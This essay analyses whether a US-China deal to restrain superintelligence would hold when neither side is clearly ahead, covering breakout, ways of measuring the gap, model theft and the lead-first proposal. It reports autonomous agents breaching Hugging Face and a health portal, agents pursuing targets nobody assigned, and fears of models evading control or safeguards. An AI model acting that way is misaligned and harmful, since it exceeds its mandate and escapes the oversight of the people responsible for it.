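# Is a US-China agreement on advanced AI stable when neither side is clearly ahead?

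## What a US-China deal on advanced AI would be, and what a small gap means

The United States and China build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and since 2024 their governments have talked, with interruptions, about the dangers. Some writers want these talks to lead to an agreement to restrain superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of intellectual work. They disagree about whether such an agreement would last. One camp expects it to collapse if the two countries are close, because either might gain a decisive advantage by secretly racing ahead for a few months. This camp wants the United States to establish a clear lead before offering terms. The other camp answers that seeking a lead provokes the conflict it is meant to prevent, and that countries with nearly equal capabilities have the best reason to agree.

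Both camps worry about breakout, a term from nuclear arms control. It means leaving an agreement, or secretly breaking it, to gain a decisive advantage before the other side can respond. A decisive advantage is a superiority so great that the other side can no longer defend itself or deter attack. Breakout time is the time from the start of the cheating to a decisive advantage. In an invented example, breakout time is six months, and the other country needs four months to notice the cheating and three more to respond. Its response comes a month too late. If it notices after two months instead, it can respond in time to stop the attempt, and a government that can foresee this has little reason to try.

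A stable agreement is one that each side prefers to keep, given what it expects the other to do. Expectations matter because even a government with no wish to cheat may break an agreement if it expects its rival to cheat first. Two governments that dislike each other may keep an agreement for decades because neither sees anything to gain by leaving.

Whether a deal would be stable is a separate question from whether the governments can reach one and whether it would be good. Kyle Chan, who studies China at the Brookings Institution, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Matt Sheehan (2026) judged in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that binding agreements with real enforcement are probably out of reach for now. Both were assessing the chance of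 reaching a deal. They may be right, but a treaty could still be stable if the two governments signed one. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in September 2026 that international dialogue must not drift toward global governance, as Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. His objection concerns whether a deal would be good, so showing that a deal would be stable would not answer it.

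### From an incident channel to a full halt

Proposals for a deal differ enormously in ambition, and the temptation to cheat differs with them.

The most modest deal would set up an incident channel, through which one government tells the other that an AI system has done something dangerous. Two breaches in 2026 gave the idea some urgency. Nearly 700 autonomous agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA, the American state broadcaster. If those agents had entered sensitive Chinese systems, it is unclear how Washington would have convinced Beijing that this was not a deliberate attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, raised this problem.

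Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA that for a channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and would probably need dedicated technical staff. Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. A government might cheat by not reporting an incident, to avoid embarrassment or protect a secret, but that would not bring either side closer to superintelligence.

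Shared safety practice goes a step further. In Sheehan's version, which he calls "AI safety in parallel", each country reduces risks for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does, so there is almost no promise to break. Meanwhile, officials and scientists exchange methods for detecting dangerous abilities, such as a model's capacity to discover new pathogens or evade its operator's control. These exchanges could also spread the abilities themselves, because knowing how to test for an ability is sometimes close to knowing how to build it. As a rough guide, Sheehan suggests that if a technique makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, Americans should probably want even an adversary to adopt it.

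Limits on computing power change the incentives. Developers train the most advanced models on very large numbers of specialised chips, so a treaty could cap the computation used to train any one model, or the number of chips a country runs for AI. Both countries would keep developing AI below the cap. A country that secretly exceeded it would pull ahead of one that complied, and would gain more if its rival complied more faithfully.

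The most far-reaching deal would be a full halt, in which both countries stop developing AI beyond an agreed level of capability. A proposal for a halt can also start in one country. In November 2026 the US congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, which would bind only American companies. In an open race, a country that advances by a month gains nothing on a rival that does the same. If both countries agree to halt and one secretly keeps working, each month's worth of progress widens the gap by a full month because the other is standing still. Secret work would presumably be slower than open work, and how much slower depends partly on verification, the means by which each side checks that the other is keeping the agreement.

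So the dispute over stability is about compute limits and halts, since there is little reason to worry that China or the United States might break out of an incident channel.

### What the two governments have agreed

The first official talks between the two countries on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because the US sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser at the time of the talks, writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that they produced no significant results, though the two sides did identify areas of risk that needed more work.

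In November 2024, in Lima, Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Few people would argue the opposite, yet the sentence took more than a year to negotiate. Sullivan gives two reasons: Chinese officials are sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so agreeing with Washington would visibly separate Beijing's position from Moscow's. In July 2026 this was still the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The Geneva channel did not continue after the administration in Washington changed. Asia Society attributes this mainly to how the channel was staffed, so an arrangement can lapse even when no one has a reason to break it.

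Talks resumed under President Trump. After his May 2026 summit with Xi in Beijing, the two governments agreed to set up a new dialogue on AI, and teams from both sides discussed AI in September alongside trade consultations, as Xinhua reported in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). In those talks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on creating an incident channel, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

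Xi's state visit to Washington followed on September 23 to 25, and each government published its own list of results. The American list, which the local news site Tulsa Today reprinted as *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announces a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a communication channel "for SI incidents". The Chinese list, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), calls the same body the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", schedules the next exchange "in November 2026", and describes the channel as being for "AI incidents". The White House also announced that the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", but the eight Chinese items include no such agreement.

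The two texts differ in vocabulary but match in substance. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, so the American title does not mean that the two countries are negotiating over superintelligence in the strict sense. Both texts provide for an exchange of views and a line for emergencies. Neither commits either country to build less of anything, and the American text leaves "incident" undefined, as Stan pointed out.

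The November round was expected around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi met on November 19. Beforehand Bessent had said that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, which would have moved them from the incident channel toward shared safety practice. What came out was thinner and partly oral:

- Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.
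- Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". Neither their content nor a timetable followed, as WGCU noted in *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).
- On the Chinese side, Xi called for more communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, in the words of Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

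The reports by AsiaOne, WGCU and VOA mention no separate session of the dialogue and no progress on the incident channel. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the governments may have counted the leaders' own conversation as the November exchange.

The military understanding is hard to place on the scale of ambition, since it restricts how armed forces use AI but not its development. It may also be harder to keep than the nuclear statement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries, and that without clearly defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on its recommendations. A commander who did so would be breaking the understanding for an advantage in battle, which is different from the breakout that worries people who argue about superintelligence.

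### Four ways to measure a gap

In the same interview, Bessent said that Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". A few weeks earlier, Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, had said that the United States keeps an advantage in AI but that China remains close enough to believe it can catch up, VOA reported. The two remarks are compatible because Bessent was talking about chips and McGuire about AI as a whole. The gap between two countries (how far one country's best AI is ahead of the other's) can look very different depending on the measure.

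The most common measure of the gap is time, meaning the number of months the country that is behind (the laggard) takes to match a model from the country that is ahead (the leader). Another is the difference in scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. Both measures describe existing models. Computing power and algorithmic leads are better indicators of what each country could build next. An algorithmic lead is knowledge of better training methods, which give more capability from the same computing power. It is also the hardest of the four to observe from outside. In discussing arms control, Sullivan similarly points out that algorithms lack the detectable signatures that let inspectors count missiles and warheads.

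An invented example shows how far the four can diverge. In January, country A releases a model that scores 80 out of 100 on some test. In July, country B reaches 80, but A now has a model that scores 84. A trains its July model with five times as much computing power as B, but B's methods need only half as much computing power as A's for the same result.

| Measure | Country A | Country B | Who leads |
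|---|---|---|---|
| Months | reached 80 in January | reached 80 in July | A, by six months |
| Benchmark score in July | 84 | 80 | A, by four points |
| Computing power in July | 5 units | 1 unit | A, fivefold |
| Algorithms | 1 unit of result per unit of computing | 2 units of result per unit of computing | B, twofold |

Multiplying the last two rows gives A 5 units of effective computing power and B 2, so A leads by two and a half times. That lead is fragile, which no single row shows. If B bought or built as many chips as A, it would have 10 effective units against A's 5. If A learned B's methods, A would have 10 against B's 2. If B stole A's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, it would have the 84-point model at once. The gap in months would then fall to zero, but the gaps in chips and methods would stay the same.

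Measuring the gap in months can also mislead, because the difference in capability that a month represents depends on the pace of progress. In the example, six months correspond to a factor of 2.5 in effective computing power. Progress might become three times as fast in an intelligence explosion, a rapid and self-reinforcing acceleration once AI does most AI research. Six months would then correspond to a factor of 2.5 × 2.5 × 2.5, or nearly 16, so a country could stay six months behind while falling further behind in capability.

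"Neither side is clearly ahead" therefore covers two situations. The countries may be close on every measure, or each may lead on a different one. In the second case, A's government may look at chips and feel safe, while B's looks at algorithms and concludes that one large chip order would put it ahead. This can be as much of a problem for stability as the first case, because a government decides whether to cheat based on what it believes about the gap.

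Whether a gap is small depends on how long a country needs to break out and how long its rival needs to notice and respond. In the earlier example, those times are six months and seven months. A country that starts eight months behind has to make up that ground first, so it needs fourteen months and its attempt fails. Eight months is then a large gap. If the rival instead needed a year and a half to notice and respond, the same gap would be too small to protect it. A lead also shortens the leader's own path to a decisive advantage, so a lead that removes the laggard's temptation to cheat may increase the leader's.

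## The argument that a deal breaks down when the race is close

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on AI safety at OpenAI before starting an investment firm. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays predicting that AI would match human experts by about 2027 and become superintelligent soon afterwards. In the chapter "The Free World Must Prevail" he calls the hope of an international safety treaty fanciful, because in a tight race any such agreement would be "extremely unstable". The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview released the same day, got him to explain why. Aschenbrenner gives the point a paragraph, a footnote and a few minutes of a conversation that lasted more than four hours. Spelled out, it goes like this:

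1. A lead of a few months could give a country a decisive advantage.
2. A country could win those months by sprinting in secret.
3. Each government knows this, and fears that the other will do it.
4. So neither can afford to hold back, whatever it has signed.

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to argue that a short lead could be decisive. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks while Iraq lost at least 3,000. He attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology. Superintelligent researchers might make a century of military progress in under a decade, so he reckons that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the coalition's.

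That timescale is still years, and the argument against a treaty only works if it is months. He therefore adds a rapid intelligence explosion, which he calls plausible, in which a few months separate roughly human-level AI from something much stronger that could, for instance, shut down an enemy's forces by hacking. He told Patel that he was pretty confident about what a country could do with superintelligence, two years and a robot workforce, but less sure how easily it could gain a decisive advantage sooner, which is the case that matters more for a treaty.

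The secret sprint would be fast because AI would be doing the research. Aschenbrenner imagines the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, running on chips, doing perhaps a decade of AI research in a year. At that rate, three months of cheating would produce two and a half years of progress at the ordinary pace. He summed up the cheat's reasoning for Patel as "If we can get three months ahead, we win." A treaty that stopped both countries just before AI could do the research would presumably leave their data centres standing, so a cheat would have little to build before starting.

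This problem is hard to escape because the governments most willing to sign a deal are also the most tempted to cheat on it. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner points out that if Washington and Beijing take superintelligence seriously enough to worry about its safety, they will also see that falling months behind could mean falling behind for good.

A deal can fail because each side fears the other will race, even if neither is trying to get ahead. Alvin Wang Graylin, a guest on the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, says it is "complete BS" that China would keep racing if the United States slowed down. Even if he is right, an American president who doesn't believe him will race anyway, and Chinese leaders who expect that will want to move first. A country's willingness to slow down only helps if the other side can verify it.

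### Thousands of warheads, or none

Enemies have kept arms control agreements before, so Aschenbrenner has to explain why an AI agreement would do worse. He told Patel that the nuclear cuts of the 1980s succeeded because they led to a stable situation. In his round numbers, the total fell from 60,000 weapons to 10,000. If one superpower had then cheated and built 20,000, the other could still have destroyed it in return, so the extra weapons would have given the cheater no advantage. A rogue state that built its first bomb would have been a problem, but no match for either superpower.

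If the limit is zero, whoever secretly builds one bomb can threaten everybody else, and nobody can threaten back. Each government has to trust all the others not to make a single weapon, and the better they comply, the more a cheat could gain.

In a footnote to *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner gives two conditions that make an agreement fragile: very low numbers of weapons, and rapid technological change, as when Germany built an air force in the 1930s while its neighbours hardly had one. An agreement to stop short of superintelligence would meet both conditions, because neither country has superintelligence and the technology is moving fast. The first to build it would be like the only country with a nuclear bomb.

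The analogy has a weakness, which Aschenbrenner tries to address. China and the United States would still have their nuclear weapons after signing an AI treaty. If those weapons kept working as a deterrent, the situation would look much more like a world with 10,000 warheads than a world with none. A country that cheated its way to superintelligence would get a richer economy and a better army, but it still couldn't attack without risking its own cities.

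So he has to argue that superintelligence would also defeat nuclear deterrence, and he thinks it probably would. In his account, better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, huge numbers of tiny drones would sabotage them, and missile defences would stop whatever was left. But a country would have to manufacture all that hardware, and three months of software progress would not be enough to do that. His argument for a lead of only months relies instead on hacking, smaller drone swarms and engineered pathogens. No one knows whether any of these could reliably disarm a nuclear power, and a government that tried and failed would lose cities to retaliation.

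The comparison with zero warheads also fits some deals, such as a full halt, better than others. A limit on computing power that left both countries with strong AI, including AI that defends their networks, might be closer to the case with thousands of warheads, because a country with a somewhat better model would still face capable models on the other side. Aschenbrenner himself says only that an agreement would be unstable "at least in the early phase around superintelligence".

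### Time to slow down

Aschenbrenner has a second reason to fear a close race, which applies even without a treaty. Companies do not yet know how to ensure that an AI much smarter than its makers will do what they intend, a problem known as alignment. He expects this problem to be most acute during the intelligence explosion, when systems change faster than people can study them. In *Situational Awareness*, he suggests that the leader may then need to pause for six months, or move a large share of its computing power from making AI stronger to making it safe.

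Whether the leading country can pause depends on the size of its lead. A country that is two years ahead can stop for six months and still be eighteen months ahead, but one that is two months ahead would end up four months behind. On Aschenbrenner's premises that could mean losing for good, so he expects the leader to go through the intelligence explosion without pausing. He also told Patel that a three-month lead would be "incredibly dangerous" because both countries would be inventing weapons so quickly that the balance of deterrence might shift every few weeks. He would rather follow the example of the atomic bomb, which the United States built while the German project was years behind.

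This is a strong argument for having time. It supports a lead only if no agreement can provide that time, because a treaty that held would let both countries slow down together without either having a lead. The safety argument for a lead therefore depends on the instability argument. The lead also has to be real. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner* that if China can steal the model weights, the race is always potentially close, and going faster on software is pointless until someone fixes that. Aschenbrenner agrees about the theft and expects the American lead to vanish unless the laboratories become much harder to steal from.

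The two arguments also conflict. If a rushed intelligence explosion is as dangerous as Aschenbrenner says, then racing ahead in secret is a poor way to win, because the country that cheats may lose control of what it builds. He says himself that barely winning such a race would probably be a pyrrhic victory. A government that believed this would have much less reason to break out of a deal, which would make a deal between equals safer. Zvi thinks that Aschenbrenner is far too optimistic about alignment, and that much of his reasoning depends on that optimism.

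The two can be reconciled if governments understand the danger but race anyway, because they would rather accept the risk from their own AI than submit to the rival's. Governments might also underestimate the risk. Either would be enough to break a deal, but both are guesses about how leaders would behave, and the instability argument looks less like a deduction if it depends on them.

### China's hope of catching up

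Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave a short version of the argument at Davos in January 2026. When the moderator suggested that his company could just slow down, he replied that it couldn't, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology "at a similar pace" and an enforceable agreement to slow down together was very hard to get, according to Infinity Compliance's *AGI timelines, AI chips, and a race no one can stop*. Amodei emphasizes enforcement, so better ways to check compliance would presumably weaken his objection.

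Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, sees a different obstacle in China being close enough to believe it can catch up. McGuire, who was once the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia, said at a council panel after the September 2026 summit that this kind of competition complicates any talks on cooperation. He added that the summit's limited results might already be near the most the relationship can support, though he still saw some use in dialogue as a way to build confidence, VOA reported. The November meeting in Shenzhen also produced little, which is consistent with his view. Washington had tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI technology only days before that meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

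McGuire had made this case at greater length in May, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He argues that an effective agreement on AI safety is unattainable as long as China thinks it can catch up and doesn't fear reprisal for cheating. He puts the US lead at eight months and wants to widen it to between 18 and 24 months. He thinks that at the current gap, Beijing would probably refuse any limit that stopped it from catching up. If it did sign, in his view, it probably wouldn't comply, and nobody could verify whether it had.

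This argument doesn't require an intelligence explosion. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, a debate with his colleague Sebastian Mallaby, McGuire says the Biden administration never tied its chip export controls to one. He wants the US to have a lead because he thinks a bigger lead is always better than a smaller one, and that managing the technology jointly with China would be "profoundly more risky" than having a significant American advantage.

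Mallaby thinks the idea of an intelligence explosion is too simple. Someone still has to put a self-improving AI to work in, say, a law firm, and it takes a long time to win over clients and satisfy them about security. He doubts that a lead of three to six months matters much. This is a fair point about the economy, but it is a weaker objection to Aschenbrenner's argument, since a government that wants to hack its rival's forces doesn't have to win over clients first.

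McGuire also worries only about China cheating, whereas Aschenbrenner expects either country to cheat in a level race. As part of his evidence, McGuire says China has a poor record of keeping arms control commitments, and that its military strategists describe arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages. He and Mallaby also argued over climate policy, which Aschenbrenner cites as an easier problem that treaties have failed to solve. Mallaby thought Americans had been wrong to write China off as a renegade, given its solar panels and electric cars. McGuire replied that China still burns more coal each year. Both points are weak evidence about breakout, because burning coal doesn't give a country a decisive advantage.

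McGuire's own account is puzzling because he says that the risk of falling further behind is the main driver of Beijing's AI policy. A country with that fear ought to like a freeze, since staying eight months behind is better than falling eighteen months behind. McGuire partly accepts this when he says that China would welcome even modest limits on American AI if it saw a wide and rapidly growing gap. In that case, where the laggard thinks the gap is heading matters at least as much as how wide it is today. A government that is eight months behind will refuse a freeze if it is catching up, but may ask for one if it is slipping.

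Some who want American leverage don't think a wider lead has to come first. Mark Beall, in a column for Townhall (2026), wrote that the Geneva talks of 2024 produced nothing because the United States had no leverage, and that it has some now. The Institute for Peace & Diplomacy (2026), commenting on McGuire's article, draws nearly the opposite lesson from a close race, arguing that as the gap narrows, neither side can safely leave the other's red lines unclear. Zvi strongly disagrees that cooperation must fail, and suspects that if it does prove impossible, American unwillingness is more likely to be the reason than Chinese unwillingness.

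### Which side a lead restrains

In a close race, each government has two reasons to cheat on a deal. It hopes to win, and it fears that the other will win first. Suppose the United States pulls two years ahead. China can no longer hope to win by sprinting for three months, and the United States no longer has to sprint out of fear. Both changes make a deal more stable, and they are the ones Aschenbrenner and McGuire have in mind. But the United States can still hope to win, now with less effort, and China has more to fear.

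Suppose a three-month lead, Aschenbrenner's figure, is enough to win. If the countries are level, either has to gain three months on the other. If the United States is two months ahead, it needs to gain only one more, while China needs to gain five. If the United States is two years ahead when both countries stop, it can restart at any time and China will have no hope of catching up. By the same reasoning used against a deal between equals, China should expect the United States to restart. This is a commitment problem, in which a side cannot make a believable promise because it will later gain by breaking it.

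Aschenbrenner expects the United States to want a deal even when it is sure of winning, because it will fear a breakneck race at the end and a desperate attack by China. He thinks it should promise, among other things, not to use superintelligence against China. When Patel asked whether such a promise could be credible, Aschenbrenner answered only that AIs would help with enforcement, which is a weak answer when the leader has the better AIs.

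McGuire thinks a much weaker China would comply because it would fear that the United States would use its superior models to catch it cheating and punish it. This explains why the laggard would comply, but McGuire doesn't say what would make the leader do so.

Fear of losing control of superintelligence might restrain the United States if it were ahead. But the same fear would also restrain both countries if they were level, so defenders of the lead-first view can't count it as a restraint only when the United States is ahead.

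### Data centres as targets

Patel's main objection was that cheating on AI might be easier to stop than cheating on nuclear weapons. The historian Richard Rhodes had once argued to him that, in a world without nuclear weapons, a country would need about six months to build a bomb, which would give the others time to agree on an invasion. Patel didn't believe it, but he told Aschenbrenner that the idea might work better for AI. Satellites can see large data centres and measure how much power they draw. A data centre that uses 100 gigawatts can't be hidden in submarines or mountains as nuclear weapons can, and a cruise missile can destroy it. A government considering a sprint would have to expect its rival to notice and attack.

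Aschenbrenner replied that this vulnerability makes the period especially dangerous. For a while after the intelligence explosion, the leader would have superintelligence running in a data centre but no robot factories or new weapons to protect it. The laggard would know that it was about to lose for good and that one strike could prevent this, so Aschenbrenner sees an "enormous incentive" to strike first. The leader could probably protect its data centres only by threatening nuclear retaliation, as Eisenhower and Kennedy did to protect West Berlin. Aschenbrenner calls that a terrible option. When Patel later asked why China wouldn't invade Taiwan or blow up a data centre in Arizona, Aschenbrenner said that China might well blow up the data centre, and could do so without anyone being able to prove who was responsible.

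Earlier in the same interview, while discussing data centres in the Middle East, Aschenbrenner makes a point that answers Patel better. He says it is hard to tell whether a data centre is training a new model or running existing ones for customers, because some kinds of training look much the same. A satellite can show that a data centre is busy, but not that it has switched from answering customers' questions to building superintelligence. A government is unlikely to risk a war over a data centre that may only be serving customers.

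The first-strike reply describes a race with no agreement in force, whereas Patel was asking whether the threat of a strike could keep an agreement in force. If both countries' data centres are vulnerable to attack and each can tell when the other cheats, neither gains by racing ahead, and the deal may hold for the same reason that nuclear deterrence has held. Such an agreement can be stable even though it would be frightening to live under and a false alarm could start a war.

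A first strike is also a danger in races that are not close. In the example Aschenbrenner gave Patel, China is somewhat behind the United States and attacks because it is losing. He would answer that a large enough lead makes an attack hopeless. But the United States has to build that lead first, and China has the motive he describes for as long as it can see the lead coming and can still attack the data centres.

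## The proposal to secure and show a lead first, then offer terms

Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States avoid a close race by gaining a clear lead before it negotiates. He set out parts of this plan in Situational Awareness and parts in his interview with Patel. The United States would first protect its laboratories from theft, keep its lead in algorithms and build its data centres at home. Each of these steps would remove a way China could still hope to win. The United States would offer China terms once both countries could see that the United States was going to win.

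The proposal starts with preventing theft because stealing American models is the cheapest way for China to catch up. As long as China can copy them, it has little reason to accept American terms.

The algorithmic lead would offset China's ability to build. Aschenbrenner notes that China added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. In 2024 he thought that its AI chips cost only two to three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance. China might therefore end up with the larger clusters, the sets of linked chips on which companies train models. But Aschenbrenner estimates that each year's improvement in training methods is equivalent to multiplying computing power by about 3.2, or half an order of magnitude. A two-year lead in methods would then be equivalent to a cluster 10 times larger, a three-year lead to one about 30 times larger,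 and a four-year lead to one 100 times larger, so China could triple its data centres and still lose.

Building clusters in the United States keeps the hardware out of foreign governments' reach. When Aschenbrenner spoke to Patel, some American companies were planning clusters in the Middle East. He feared that a government there could steal the weights and pass them to China, or seize the chips. If a quarter of the computing power were in such countries and they seized it, the American advantage over them would shrink to three to one.

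In the fourth step, Aschenbrenner wants the outcome to be clear to both governments before either makes an offer, because China will not settle while it thinks it can win, and the United States will not offer much while it fears losing.

In Aschenbrenner's rough outline, the United States would then share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, offer China its "slice of the galaxy", and promise not to interfere in China's affairs. China could have computing power up to an agreed ratio, which "opposing AIs or whatever" would enforce. In return, China would accept American-led rules on safety and on the spread of new weapons.

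He takes the idea from the nuclear bargain, which he calls the only path shown to work. The United States helped other countries with civilian nuclear technology in exchange for a regime against the spread of the bomb. But this worked mainly on countries that were not racing the United States. The Soviet Union, which was racing it, rejected the Baruch Plan for international control when only the United States had the bomb.

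### A lead that can be copied

A spy could steal a lab's model weights or its training methods. Aschenbrenner compares stealing the weights, which are the trained model itself, to getting a replica of the atomic bomb. With a copy of a model that can do AI research, China could start an intelligence explosion on its own chips, and might finish first if it took fewer precautions. Training methods can be used to build the next model. In 2024 he considered their theft the more urgent problem, because a stolen GPT-4 would not have been useful for long, whereas a new method might be worth years of progress. He thinks someone could explain the essentials in a one-hour call.

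As Zvi pointed out, faster research is pointless until someone fixes this, which is why the plan begins with security.

Patel doubted that secrets were worth so much, because several people often invent the same thing at about the same time, and China might find the next method on its own. Aschenbrenner answered that even a six-month lead would matter. He pointed to trading firms, which often keep their edge for years even though an employee could give away their methods in an hour's conversation. This is a decent reply, but a trading firm's main competitor is not usually a foreign intelligence service.

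Aschenbrenner argued that AI laboratories in 2024 were easy to steal from. Google DeepMind had published a scale of security levels from zero to four (four meant resisting a state) and rated itself at zero. Prosecutors had charged a man with stealing AI code from Google and taking it to China. According to Aschenbrenner, the man got past Google's monitoring by copying the code into Apple Notes and exporting it as a PDF. Aschenbrenner wanted companies to quickly reach the security standard of a good trading firm. Later they would need data centres cut off from outside networks, security clearances for staff and checks on every piece of hardware. He thought they could not do this without the government, and he expected them to fall behind.

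Two years later Amodei was still asking for stronger protection against model theft, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (2026) reported. But the loudest complaints of 2025 and 2026 are about distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, which falls short of theft. In September 2026 Anthropic claimed that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had routed nearly 300,000 user requests through Anthropic's model Claude and passed the results off as its own, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. American officials speak of "industrial-scale" theft. Beijing calls the claims groundless and accuses Washington of a double standard.

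Anthropic's representative Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate that the company had already closed its service to majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. But access continued, and NDTV found merchants on Chinese shopping sites such as Taobao selling ready-made Claude profiles and relaying questions through servers abroad. Attackers can also misuse a model without owning it. China Books Review's *Before parity* notes that in November 2025 Anthropic accused a Chinese state-sponsored group of using its models to run an espionage campaign.

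Much of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in tighter export controls because they would hurt its competitors. Anthropic urged such controls in July 2026, arguing that distillation was closing the gap (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). The accusations may well be true, but they are a poor basis for estimating how much China gained.

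ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the US, and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if it could not follow American work. The article calls this following "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind another rider. Drafting includes distillation, copying efficiency gains that American laboratories have already proved, buying the same specialised training data more cheaply, reading blog posts, picking up ideas at San Francisco house parties, and espionage.

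If the estimate is right, following the leader has roughly halved the gap. This supports Aschenbrenner's order of steps, but it also suggests that security will not achieve what he wants. Guards and disconnected data centres do not stop others from learning from blog posts and proven ideas, or from distilling any model that answers paying customers. Even if the United States somehow blocked every channel, its lead would be thirteen or fourteen months, short of Aschenbrenner's two years and the 18 to 24 months that McGuire asks for.

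### Showing the lead without giving it away

Suppose the United States has a training method that helps as much as a cluster ten times larger would. Explaining the method to convince Beijing would give Beijing the method. But if the United States only announces that it has one, Beijing has little reason to believe it, since the United States could make the same announcement if it were bluffing.

The fourth step of Aschenbrenner's plan requires the leader to prove what it can do, but even the fact that something works can be worth hiding. During the Second World War, faulty measurements had persuaded German physicists that graphite was useless for controlling a chain reaction, so they relied on heavy water instead. In America, Enrico Fermi had found that graphite would work. He was furious when Leo Szilard asked him to keep this quiet, but in the end he did not publish. Aschenbrenner considers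 this secrecy a key reason the German bomb project failed and uses the story to argue for secrecy, but it is an equally good argument against his fourth step.

Computing power is easier to show, because chips are just as useful after a satellite has photographed the data centre. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts US computing power at roughly 16 times China's. But China's best models are only about half a year behind despite this, so photographs of data centres will not persuade Beijing that it has lost.

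The remaining way to show a lead is through results, and the most convincing ones come from cyber capability. If a model finds serious flaws in widely used software, its developers can prove its ability without revealing how they trained it.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview came close to such a demonstration in the spring of 2026, though Anthropic did not present it as a message to China. The company claimed the model was exceptionally good at finding ways to break into software. China Books Review reported that one analyst called it the "atomic bomb" of cyberwarfare. Anthropic let a small group of institutions use it to find and fix their weaknesses before others could exploit them.

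Displaying a weapon this way weakens it, because each repair removes a target. As China Books Review points out, China also benefits when companies patch software that the whole world uses. The United States keeps the more important part of its lead, the skill of finding new flaws, but perhaps not for long. Amodei expected Chinese and open-source developers to match the model within six to twelve months. Late in the year, 80,000 Hours still expected a Chinese equivalent within months. If these forecasts are right, the lead will last a year at most, which is too short to make a great power give up.

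China Books Review's article also predicted that Chinese intelligence would target Mythos with every resource it had, and warned that Beijing would have more reason for sabotage the further behind it believed it was. Trump and Xi met in May and agreed to set up their AI dialogue. The timing is weak evidence that Mythos gave the US leverage, because the summit had been scheduled before Mythos appeared and the Iran war had only delayed it.

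Washington's reaction is better documented. Anthropic released a newer model, Claude Fable 5, on a Tuesday in June. It was offline by Friday, after the Commerce Department sent the company a private letter restricting access from abroad and by foreign nationals inside the United States. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* (2026), with McGuire as guest, attributed the letter to worries that users could bypass the model's safeguards. Jacob Helberg, the architect of Washington's technology initiative Pax Silica, later said that the brief curbs on Fable and Mythos were meant to protect infrastructure, according to The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026). Whatever the reason, a government that has just seen a dangerous ability tends to want to restrict access to it. That is sensible for security, but it makes the lead harder for others to judge.

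### Amodei's rule for spending a lead

Aschenbrenner wants a lead partly so that the leader can use some of it to work on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that it is time to do this, for two reasons. AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, because it increasingly helps to build its successors. And in the attack on Hugging Face, agents sacrificed themselves for the group and went after targets that nobody had given them. Amodei worries that in six to twelve months a swarm of such agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

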